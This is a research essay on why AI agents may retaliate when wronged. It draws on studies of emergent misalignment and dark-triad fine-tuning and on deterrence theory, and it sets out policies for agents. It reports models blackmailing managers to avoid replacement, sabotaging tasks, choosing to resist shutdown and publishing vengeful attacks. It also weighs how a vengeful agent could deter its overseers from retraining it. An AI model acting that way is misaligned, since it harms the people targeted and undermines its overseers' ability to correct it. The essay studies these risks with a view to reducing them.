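Anthropic's study of emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which included the anger-steering experiment, found that the model inherits the patterns from pretraining and that post-training changes when they become active. Post-training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Anthropic's explanation is that developers can't specify how an assistant should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people.

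*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about blackmail. The evidence favoured the explanation that post-training had failed to cover such situations, so the model fell back on its pretraining, over the explanation that post-training had accidentally rewarded blackmail. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, without the tools an agent uses. In a scenario with email and a threat of replacement, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had some other name than when it was called Claude.

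A more direct test is to change the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The models then answered 4,174 questions about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown, each with one good and one bad option. The invented documents matched the situations in some of the questions but not the others.

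| Pretraining text | Bad option chosen, matched questions | Bad option chosen, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Exposing a model to text about AIs affects how it answers as an AI, at least for small models on multiple-choice questions. However, few if any of those questions are about revenge, and text about human feuds may not affect models in the same way.

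Human text also records apologies, pardons and court judgments, so a model that learns from people needn't become vengeful. The matplotlib agent's tirade and its apology are both familiar kinds of blog post. The models studied often punish on the occasions when people would, but without the limits people put on punishment. Those that Liu and colleagues tested punished unfairness but not in proportion to it. Models also reproduce the form of an apology without its substance, as Mistral did in the experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues.

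The model may follow different norms depending on the kind of text a prompt resembles. A tester could check this by describing the same broken contract as a scene from a thriller, a complaint to a trade association and a legal filing. If the agent takes revenge only in the thriller, it should be safer in ordinary work than a dramatic test suggests, unless the prompts it receives there also read like fiction.

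### Hostility that spreads from narrow training

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, can change behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the original finding by Betley and colleagues that models fine-tuned on code with security holes became harmful in unrelated conversations. When the same code was presented as teaching material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The models seem to have learned what sort of character would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

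In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta hostile characters by fine-tuning them to give the most extreme answers to personality questionnaires. The "dark triad" is psychologists' term for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The smallest training set had only 36 questions. The researchers then gave the models moral dilemmas in which neither the consequences nor ordinary moral rules would justify doing harm. The models endorsed the harm in 22.3% of cases before fine-tuning and in 44.3% after training on all three traits. They also told more lies for their own gain (1.44 out of a possible 3, up from 1.03). Training on the opposite answers lowered the models' scores on a separate questionnaire about dark traits.

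Nobody had wronged the models in these dilemmas, so the results show callousness rather than revenge. The effect also varied considerably between models.

Ordinary-looking examples can have similar effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used software to search for harmless-looking sets of about 150 questions and answers that change a model in unexpected ways. They found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including threatening the user and losing composure when the user is hostile, either by apologising endlessly or by insulting the user back. They searched with a Qwen model of only 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the sets had the intended effect on all five other models they tried.

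The effects are often small. The Qwen model never threatened anyone before fine-tuning, so a set could qualify if the judge, another language model, rated just three of 96 answers as threatening. Some sets lost their effect when Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning. The prompts that test for threats range from everyday requests to quarrels in which the user insults the model. A tester should compare the model's answers to these two kinds of prompt to separate retaliation from a general tendency to threaten.

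Researchers disagree about why the effects of such training spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the spread to a pattern of activations that exists before fine-tuning and is used by four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that the subject of the training affects both the resulting character and how reliably it describes itself. Models that turned hostile after different kinds of training may therefore take revenge in different circumstances.

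### What a prompt can bring out

A one-paragraph prompt can change a model's behaviour as much as fine-tuning on dozens of examples, and often more. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) compared prompting with steering in Llama 3.3 70B. To steer the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features that people can try to label. They strengthened three features that were more active when the model answered questionnaires as a manipulative character than as a kind one. They also gave the unsteered model a prompt telling it to be Machiavellian. The behaviour score below comes from 12 invented situations and runs from 1 to 5 (darkest).

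| Condition | Behaviour score | Harm endorsed when nothing justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.38 | 20% |
| Steered towards dark traits | 2.15 | 48% |
| Steered away from dark traits | 1.33 | 40% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 40% |

One of the 12 situations directly tests whether the model would retaliate after a public insult. Steering raised the retaliation score from 2.00 to 3.40. Of the three features steered individually, only the one labelled as acting without consequences raised it, to 2.40. Steering didn't change the model's willingness to deceive, so a tester who looked only for lying would have missed the increase in retaliation. Each condition had only five runs, and a single question about an insult is weak evidence for conclusions about revenge.

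The Machiavellian prompt was an explicit request for dark behaviour, but operators usually write something milder, such as the line in the matplotlib agent's personality file about not standing down. Adding one sentence to a prompt can change how a model responds to defection in a game. A developer who finds vengeful behaviour in a deployed agent should therefore first run the same model without the operator's instructions. If the behaviour disappears, the operator can fix it by changing the instructions, though the developer may still want to know why the model followed them so readily.

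### Curating text and screening examples

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data reduced bad choices more than filtering out bad examples, which flagged 9.3% of the documents. After post-training, with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with the added documents chose badly in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. Developers could therefore try this on a model they have already largely trained.

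To reduce retaliation, the added text would show AIs that don't take revenge when they are cheated, insulted or threatened. Anthropic similarly proposes including more text that shows composure under pressure. But if the AIs in these stories never object to anything, a model might learn to let everyone cheat it. Deleting accounts of revenge is also risky. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a tendency more easily when the model has already learned to represent it.

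Screening the examples used in post-training may matter more than screening books and web pages. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on documents written by people did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and answers made from the same content did. A war memoir in the pretraining text therefore probably matters less than an example in which the assistant retaliates against a rude customer. The Center also recommends telling the people who write examples how to handle conflicts between several parties, so that their own retaliation doesn't end up in the data.

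Screening will miss a lot, though. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read sets of examples and choose which of eight behaviours each set would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most sets caused several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered that the model would resist being shut down, which two-thirds of the sets caused.

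Diluting harmful training data with harmless examples is not a safe alternative. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing the two, or fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. An agent trained this way might pass a standard set of games and take revenge only in disputes like those in its harmful examples.

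### Changing what training rewards

When agents train against each other, the Center recommends selecting them on their own scores instead of their rank, and giving them some reward for benefiting others. It also recommends replacing zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. These changes remove a reason for spite, and the arithmetic of the ranking example supports them, but they do nothing about spite that comes from human text. A reward for benefiting others could also teach agents to tolerate cheats, so developers need to show that the agents can still compete.

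Another proposal is to search for inputs that provoke spiteful behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This could expose a GRIM-like punishment that ordinary training never triggers. However, fixing the cases the search finds may leave the rest untouched. Kutasov and colleagues tried something similar with blackmail and two other kinds of misconduct, and their average results for Claude Sonnet 4 show how much the type of example matters:

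| Added training examples | Size, in word fragments | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its values | 29 million | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

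The small set of advice also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour, while training on dilemmas close to the original test improved the score on that test without making the model much better behaved elsewhere. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the blackmail scenario, and it almost never blackmails, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, training an agent on the repeated prisoner's dilemma until it forgives every slip may not make it more forgiving in other situations.

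For retaliation, the counterpart of the advice set would be conversations in which a user who has been cheated asks the model what to do. The model would explain why to ask for repayment first, why to check whether the wrong was an accident, and why not to retaliate against the cheat's family. Whether this would carry over to an agent that is itself cheated is an open question, and fairly easy to test.

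### Steering and written guidelines

Steering a model towards forgiveness can change what it writes more than what it does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) derived a forgiveness pattern for Qwen 2.5-7B by comparing its answers under instructions to forgive and instructions to hold grudges. Adding the pattern led GPT-4.1-mini to rate the model's explanations as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving in a costly punishment game, a game about choosing partners, and a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it. In the trust game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent about $30 of its $100 as a careful first step. The unsteered model wrote sympathetically about the partner's difficulties and put more emphasis on the possible gains from investing.

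The result shows that testers have to measure a model's moves as well as its words. It doesn't show that steering made the model vindictive, because a small first payment to someone who has cheated before is arguably sensible. Steering away from a bad trait is no safer. In Berg and Lulla's experiment, it left the behaviour score almost unchanged and doubled the share of unjustified harm the model endorsed.

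Training a model not to express anger has a similar weakness. Anthropic warns that the patterns underlying the anger may survive and that the model may learn to hide them. It suggests monitoring such patterns while the model runs and checking what the agent is doing when anger or desperation rises. This monitoring would miss a model that retaliates because it has learned a rule, without any rise in either.

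There is better evidence for training models on written character guidelines. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents discussing it, along with stories about AIs that behave well, and trained a model on them in the style of pretraining. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements of this kind also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The main risk is that a model learns to recite the guidelines without acting on them. A developer can check for this by cheating the agent in a setting the guidelines don't mention, to see whether it retaliates.

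### Whether human norms would be good enough

Models will inevitably pick up some behaviour from human text, so developers have to decide how much effort to spend on removing what people would recognise as ordinary retaliation. There is a reasonable case for leaving it alone, because human retaliation is fairly predictable. People mostly match a punishment to the offence, are much more patient when a defection could be an accident, and seldom punish at their own expense when they can simply stop cooperating. Anyone who deals with an agent that behaves this way knows roughly what to expect, which is valuable. The Center itself wants AI systems to punish sometimes, provided they do so to discourage bad behaviour and not out of a wish to hurt.

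People's circumstances do much to limit human revenge. An angry person gets tired, worries about being hit back, and risks shame or arrest. An agent like the one in the matplotlib case doesn't tire, and its operator can delete it before anyone holds it to account. A model can also be involved in far more disputes than a person. Someone who has ten serious disputes a year and overreacts in 1% of them does so about once a decade. If copies of one model with the same failure rate handle a million disputes a year, they overreact 10,000 times a year, and anyone who discovers what provokes one copy can provoke them all.

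Human limits on punishment also weaken when the punisher loses nothing by punishing. The Center points out that various belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment, far more than deterrence could require. An agent that can delete an account or publish an accusation while losing almost nothing is closer to that situation than to a player in a laboratory game who must spend some of ten tokens to punish.

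On the evidence so far, it is hard to rely on the case for tolerating punishment norms that models inherit from people. The models that punish like people often lack people's restraint about how much to give up in order to punish and how severely to do it. Inherited norms look acceptable for an agent whose worst response is to stop trading with a cheat. For an agent that could do lasting damage, a developer would need to show that the model had also learned the limits, by testing whether it punishes less when the offence is small, the harm was accidental or the wrongdoer has already been punished.

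## Choosing how an agent should respond when wronged or threatened

A developer who knows how to make an agent less vengeful still has to judge whether doing so would leave it defenceless. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades that people who are known to retaliate even when it hurts them have an advantage over people who weigh the consequences first. If the same is true of agents, one that doesn't retaliate may be an easy target.

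### How a taste for revenge can protect its owner

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the seller can get the third party to cancel the bet. It also fails if the seller has already committed himself to a minimum of $19,000 in the same way, because then there is no sale, although many prices would have suited both of them.

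Anger, like the bet, can make a commitment credible, as the economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that anger makes people punish a cheat, and guilt stops them cheating, even when they would do otherwise if they coolly calculated their own interests. Prospect magazine illustrates the theory with a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but once free she would lose nothing by breaking her promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could expose the other. Few victims have such a crime to confess, and Frank argues that emotions usually make people's commitments credible instead. A review in The New York Review of Books reports his conclusion that selfish, calculating people would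 do much worse than impulsive, emotional ones.

People can often tell that someone is angry from their face and voice, which are hard to fake. An agent can easily write a furious message whatever its disposition, so the message is weak evidence of how it will act. Rivals would have to learn its disposition from its past behaviour, its developer's published guidelines or their own tests of the same model.

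Vengefulness doesn't always last, even among people. *Equilibrium Vengeance*, a 2002 working paper, models a population in which people sometimes act by mistake and sometimes misjudge one another. In the model's long run, either vengeful and non-vengeful people coexist and both gain, or only the non-vengeful survive and nobody gains from dealing with anyone else.

### Carrying out a threat that has failed

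The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would punish the leaders responsible, but it would also kill millions of innocent people and might endanger everyone else. Kavka concluded that the country could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

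Many moral philosophers have held that it is always wrong to intend something one knows to be wrong. Kavka replied that an intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention has effects of its own, and if it works the act never happens. He added that a rational and morally good person couldn't form such an intention, because nobody can sincerely plan to do what he sees conclusive reasons not to do. Such a person would first have to make himself less rational or less good. A developer who trained an agent to be vengeful for deterrence would be making this kind of change to the agent.

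The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the paradox in 1984, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, then it is rational to carry it out, even if the retaliation would make no sense on its own. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, answered that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so someone can consistently approve of one and condemn the other.

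Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) tests Gauthier's view with an extreme case. Two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb in order to enslave the other, who can stay free only by becoming a person who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's view, it would be rational to refuse and die.

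Gauthier replied that a person may drop a disposition that has turned out to make his life worse. In Parfit's revised story, ignoring threats has already saved the man's life once, so the disposition has been good for him overall, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Refusing the coconut would still be absurd. Parfit concluded that it can be irrational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

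By then Gauthier had given up part of his position. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) compares threats with promises. Suppose two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The one whose crops ripen first promises to return the help, and when he keeps his promise he is still better off than if he had made none. By contrast, if a farmer threatens to let a shared lane decay unless his neighbour helps to maintain it, and the neighbour refuses, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier concluded that it is often rational to keep promises at a loss but normally irrational to carry out a single failed threat. Developers can therefore train an agent to keep promises at a loss without also training it to take revenge at a loss.

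Gauthier kept one exception, for threats made as part of a general policy. A firm that always retaliates against competitors who cut prices may lose by retaliating in a particular case and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. He thought it rational for the firm to retaliate even in that case. He excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, where the agent would lose more by carrying out the threat than it could ever gain from the whole policy.

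### What a reputation for revenge is worth

Gauthier's exception fits a language model better than a person, because copies of one model may handle many disputes and rivals can learn how all the copies behave. Whether revenge is worthwhile then depends on how many attacks it prevents.

Suppose an attack costs the agent 4 points and retaliating costs it another 3. Every encounter involves someone who would attack an agent that never retaliates, and a reputation for revenge deters a share d of these people. Deterrence saves the agent 4d points per encounter, and retaliating against the rest costs it 3(1 − d). In 10% of encounters the agent also punishes someone who did nothing, which costs it 0.3 points on average. Vengefulness therefore changes its payoff per encounter by

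4d − 3(1 − d) − 0.3 = 7d − 3.3

which is positive only if d exceeds about 0.47.

People punished for something they didn't do may hit back. If the agent then loses 4 points, as it does in any other attack, d must exceed 0.53. The agent may also mistake their retaliation for a new attack and retaliate again. It loses 7 points in each round of such a feud. If the feud has a chance r of continuing after each round, it lasts 1/(1 − r) rounds on average, so the agent loses an average of 0.7/(1 − r) points per encounter through wrongful blame.

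| Situation | Vengefulness pays if d exceeds |
|---|---|
| The agent never blames the wrong person | 0.43 |
| It punishes an innocent person in 10% of encounters | 0.47 |
| The innocent person hits back once | 0.53 |
| The feud then continues half the time after each round | 0.63 |
| The feud continues 80% of the time | 0.93 |
| Nobody hits back, but only 1 encounter in 10 involves an attacker | 0.86 |

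If r is above about 0.83, vengefulness loses points even when it deters every attacker. Two vengeful agents that each believe the other started the quarrel could easily reach that level.

The last row probably best describes most deployed agents, since few of the people they deal with intend to attack them. If fewer than about 1 encounter in 13 involves an attacker, and the agent still punishes an innocent person in 1 encounter in 10, no amount of deterrence makes up for the mistakes.

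The calculation also compares vengefulness with doing nothing, which favors vengefulness because ordinary measures such as demanding a refund or ending the contract deter people too. Suppose these measures already deter 60% of attackers and vengefulness would raise this to 80%. The agent gains 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points from the extra deterrence but loses 3 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9 points from retaliating and from its mistakes. A developer should also count the harm to innocent people, who lose another 0.5 points per encounter if each punishment takes 5 points from its target.

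### Refusing to give in

An agent can refuse to give in to threats without ever retaliating, because refusing means only that it doesn't pay.

Suppose an extortionist demands 2 points from an agent and threatens to cause 4 points of harm, though he would lose 1 point by carrying out the threat. If the agent gives in with probability g, and he carries out the threat whenever it doesn't, he gains 2g − (1 − g), or 3g − 1, on average. He profits only if the agent gives in more than a third of the time. An agent known to refuse more than two-thirds of the time therefore makes the threat unprofitable without harming anyone. An extortionist who only bluffs may keep trying, since he loses nothing when the agent refuses, but the agent loses nothing either.

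Refusing can be risky because some people carry out their threats even when they gain nothing by it. In this example, an agent loses 2 points each time it pays and 4 points each time it refuses and the extortionist goes ahead, so refusing is better if fewer than half of them go ahead. If the threatened harm were 100 points, refusing would be better only if fewer than 2% did. Parfit's islander is an extreme case of the same problem. An agent should therefore pass threats of catastrophic harm to a human instead of applying a fixed rule.

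The agent also has to tell threats from ordinary warnings. On Gauthier's definition, carrying out a threat makes both sides worse off. A supplier who says he will stop deliveries until the customer pays is protecting himself and would stop even if the warning had no effect. Someone who says he will publish a customer's private messages unless she pays usually has no reason to publish them except to make her pay. A tester can give the agent pairs of messages like these and check that it refuses the extortionist but still pays the supplier.

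### Making carried-out threats less harmful

Refusing to give in to a threat does not reduce the harm if someone carries out the threat. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have proposed two ways to reduce that harm.

In 2018 Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless outcome that it cares about avoiding as much as real harm. His example was the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. Extortionists would then have a reason to threaten to make the sphere, and carrying out a failed threat would do no real harm. Similarly, a company's agent might value a worthless file as much as the customer records.

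This works only if the agent would give up as much to save the worthless file as to save the records. Otherwise extortionists will go back to threatening the records. Threats against a worthless file may also be easier to make and carry less legal risk, so there could be more of them. Developers can shape a model's preferences only roughly, so they probably cannot install such a goal reliably today.

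Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general idea, safe Pareto improvements, in a 2021 paper. Two people who each have an agent acting for them agree to change the agents' instructions in a way that can't leave either person worse off, however the agents would have played. The game of Chicken is one example. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both swerve, 1 and 5 if only one does, 0 each in a crash), selfish drivers in equilibrium each drive straight two times out of three. They therefore crash in 4 meetings out of 9 and get 1.67 points each on average.

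Now suppose the owners arrange for the cars to stop automatically just before a crash. Stopping is worth 2 points to each owner, but they tell their agents to play as if it were worth 0. The agents choose as before, so the only change is that every crash becomes a stop, and the average rises to 2.56. This works only if the agents follow the instruction. If they treated stopping as worth 2, each would do better by driving on, whatever the other did, and both owners would always get 2. Each owner must therefore be able to check the other's instructions, which should be easier with software than with people.

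### Whether gentler agents get exploited

The Center on Long-Term Risk says its recommendations could backfire mainly by removing the benefits of vengefulness. If an AI that shares human values becomes less spiteful and its rivals notice, they may offer it worse deals.

The Center expects the effect to be small, because rivals' behaviour probably won't depend much on how spiteful the AI is. Rivals may not know what shaped its preferences, or may have committed to a strategy before they learn anything about it. The Center also expects work on spite to matter most when other efforts to align an AI have failed, in which case the AI that becomes easier to exploit doesn't share human values anyway. It judges that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

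The argument about missing information is weaker for publicly available language models, since rivals can test them in advance. But such tests would also show that an agent refuses to give in, keeps records and stops dealing with cheats. These behaviors protect the agent without requiring any wish to hurt others.

Spite also makes fights more likely, because a spiteful agent counts its opponent's losses as gains. If an agent values each point its opponent loses at 0.3 points of its own, a conflict in which both sides lose 5 points counts as a loss of only 3.5 for that agent. It will therefore turn down settlements that a selfish agent would accept. The Center adds that spite could stop AIs that share human values from forming alliances against those that don't.

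### Policies for a deployed agent

Developers and operators can choose from several practical policies. The table shows the points per round under each policy against a partner who defects in every round, once the agent has noticed the cheating. It uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier.

| Policy | Agent earns | Cheat earns | If the defection was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, in proportion to the wrong | 1 | 1 | Retaliates once, which may start a cycle with a partner who also retaliates |
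| Generous tit-for-tat, overlooking one defection in three | 0.67 | 2.33 | Usually returns to cooperation within a few rounds |
| Leaving | Whatever another partner offers | 0 | Loses a good partner |
| Reporting to a human or institution, while still cooperating | 0 until someone acts | 5 until someone acts | The human can find out that it was a mistake |
| No retaliation | 0 | 5 | No harm done |

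Proportionate tit-for-tat works best when the agent can see clearly what the other side did and the stakes in each round are small. The response should never exceed the wrong, and it should stop once the other side makes amends. Generous tit-for-tat is better when messages get lost or tools fail, since two copies of a strict retaliator can trade defections for a long time after one slip. Its generosity loses the agent a third of a point per round against a persistent cheat, so an operator might limit how many defections the agent may overlook.

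Leaving is usually the best protection where other partners exist, and it needs the least judgment about who was at fault. It does little for an agent that can't choose its partners, such as one that must deal with a single government office. A large buyer can also ruin a small supplier by leaving, so the agent should ask its owner before ending an important relationship.

Reporting is a good response to serious wrongs because an agent's owner can do things that the agent shouldn't do on its own, such as suing or calling the police. The report should go to the owner or someone the owner has chosen. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, an impostor got an agent to email accusations against an invented man to its contacts. Most of the argument for making an agent vengeful doesn't apply to an ordinary business, which has contracts, insurance and courts, whereas Kavka's country had no reliable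 way to protect itself except by threatening retaliation.

Never retaliating is reasonable when the agent has nothing to lose, for example when a customer insults a support agent. But if the agent controls money or data, never retaliating invites theft.

Take the purchasing agent whose supplier kept the deposit and sold the parts to a competitor. It should first check the order records and ask the supplier for an explanation, in case there has been a mistake. If the supplier can't give a good one, the agent should ask for the deposit back, place no new orders with him, find another source for the parts and send its owner the evidence. It shouldn't forward the old complaint about the supplier's expenses to his employer, because that would not recover the money or protect the next order.

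### What developers tell their models

Developers' published guidelines favour restraint, though in different ways. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model may set boundaries when it finds an interaction distressing, or when people insult or persistently abuse it. Anthropic had already let some Claude models end abusive conversations in its chat application. With other agents, Claude is meant to begin with courtesy and good faith, adjust as it learns how they behave, and be wary of those that turn hostile. This is roughly a policy of conditional cooperation that ends in refusal or withdrawal rather than punishment.

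The constitution also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and tells Claude to respect them even if it will later be retrained to break them. Claude can therefore refuse to give in to a threat without retaliating. If Claude objects to what Anthropic does, it may say so and decline to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage work, escape or resist shutdown and retraining. At least for now, it also may not report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation.

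The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this mainly by limiting the goals a model may have. It tells the model not to pursue self-preservation or the avoidance of shutdown as ends in themselves, and not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. An agent following these rules should not punish anyone on its own initiative, whether it was wronged itself or saw someone else wronged. The Model Spec also says that text from web pages, emails and tools has no authority by default, so adding a threat to a demand in an email does not make it an instruction.

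Neither set of guidelines specifies how many missed deliveries an agent should forgive or when it should change suppliers, so operators have to write such rules themselves. The matplotlib case suggests that a vague instruction about never backing down can do harm.

### When people wrong the agent

People can also wrong agents, or do things to them that a person in the same position would resent. People insult agents for fun, lie to them, retrain them to hold different values and shut them down. Models in simulated offices have blackmailed managers who were about to replace them, though probably to save themselves rather than to retaliate.

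A vengeful agent would be especially dangerous because it could deter the people who are supposed to correct it. If engineers expect an agent to leak files when they retrain it, some will put off the retraining, which is the effect Schelling and Frank attribute to a reputation for revenge. Developers should therefore not accept vengefulness in an agent, even if it is useful against outsiders, unless they can show that the agent never directs it at its overseers.

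Shutdown also removes the ordinary reasons for good behaviour. Gauthier's farmer has no selfish reason to return his neighbour's help because he is selling his farm and retiring to Florida. An agent that will be deleted next week is in a similar position because neither future cooperation nor future punishment can affect it. An agent that punishes only to deter has nothing to gain from retaliating before it is deleted, but a vengeful one still has a motive. Developers therefore need to know whether an agent is vengeful before they announce its replacement.

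Researchers have some evidence that models react consistently to bad treatment. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) compared three measures of what it calls functional wellbeing: which of two experiences a model preferred, how it said it felt, and whether it changed its tone or used a tool to end the conversation. The three measures agreed more closely in more capable models. CAIS leaves open whether the models experience anything. Ending a conversation is a way of leaving, so these results don't show resentment. To find resentment, a tester would have to let a mistreated model harm the person responsible, even though doing so would leave the model worse off, and compare it with a model that had been treated well.

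CAIS also argues that control alone can't keep a capable AI safe, since an AI that obeys only because people have power over it may stop when that power weakens. It suggests building AIs that share a long history with particular people and so come to care about them. That could reduce grievances against those people, but it might produce grievances on their behalf. Writing about soldiers, Lewis doubted that a man could love his country without being at all disposed to harm its enemies. He thought that loyalty and vengefulness come together in people, and an agent that learned loyalty from human writing might have learned vengefulness too. Testers should therefore check how the agent responds when someone cheats its favourite user, as well as when someone cheats the agent itself.

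### Rights as an alternative to conflict

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argued in their 2024 paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could give AIs a reason to avoid conflict with humans. They consider future AIs that are powerful and have their own goals. Current law lets people shut down or alter such an AI whenever they like, and the AI would lose little by resisting. Each side therefore has a reason to attack first, as in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

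Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. People and AIs could then trade many times, and a side that attacked would lose the benefits of all later trade. With the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, peace is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least 1/2. A right to sue would also give a wronged AI an alternative to retaliation, much as courts do for people.

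The argument assumes that neither side can win outright. If an AI could attack once and then take 5 points in every later round, instead of the 3 it would earn from trade, trade would never be worth more to it than attacking. The argument also assumes that the AI wants things money can buy. A vengeful AI might give up profitable trade to hurt someone, and owning property would give it more means to do so.

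Another objection is that granting rights to AIs because they might attack rewards them for being dangerous. Other AIs, and the companies that build them, would learn that threats work. As in the extortion example, a threat benefits an agent only if it makes the agent more likely to get what it wants. The objection therefore applies to a government that gives an AI contract rights after the AI threatens a power grid, because this encourages further threats. If the government granted the same rights in advance, under a general rule that covered AIs that had never threatened anyone, an AI would gain nothing by making a threat. The government could also withdraw the rights from any AI that made one.
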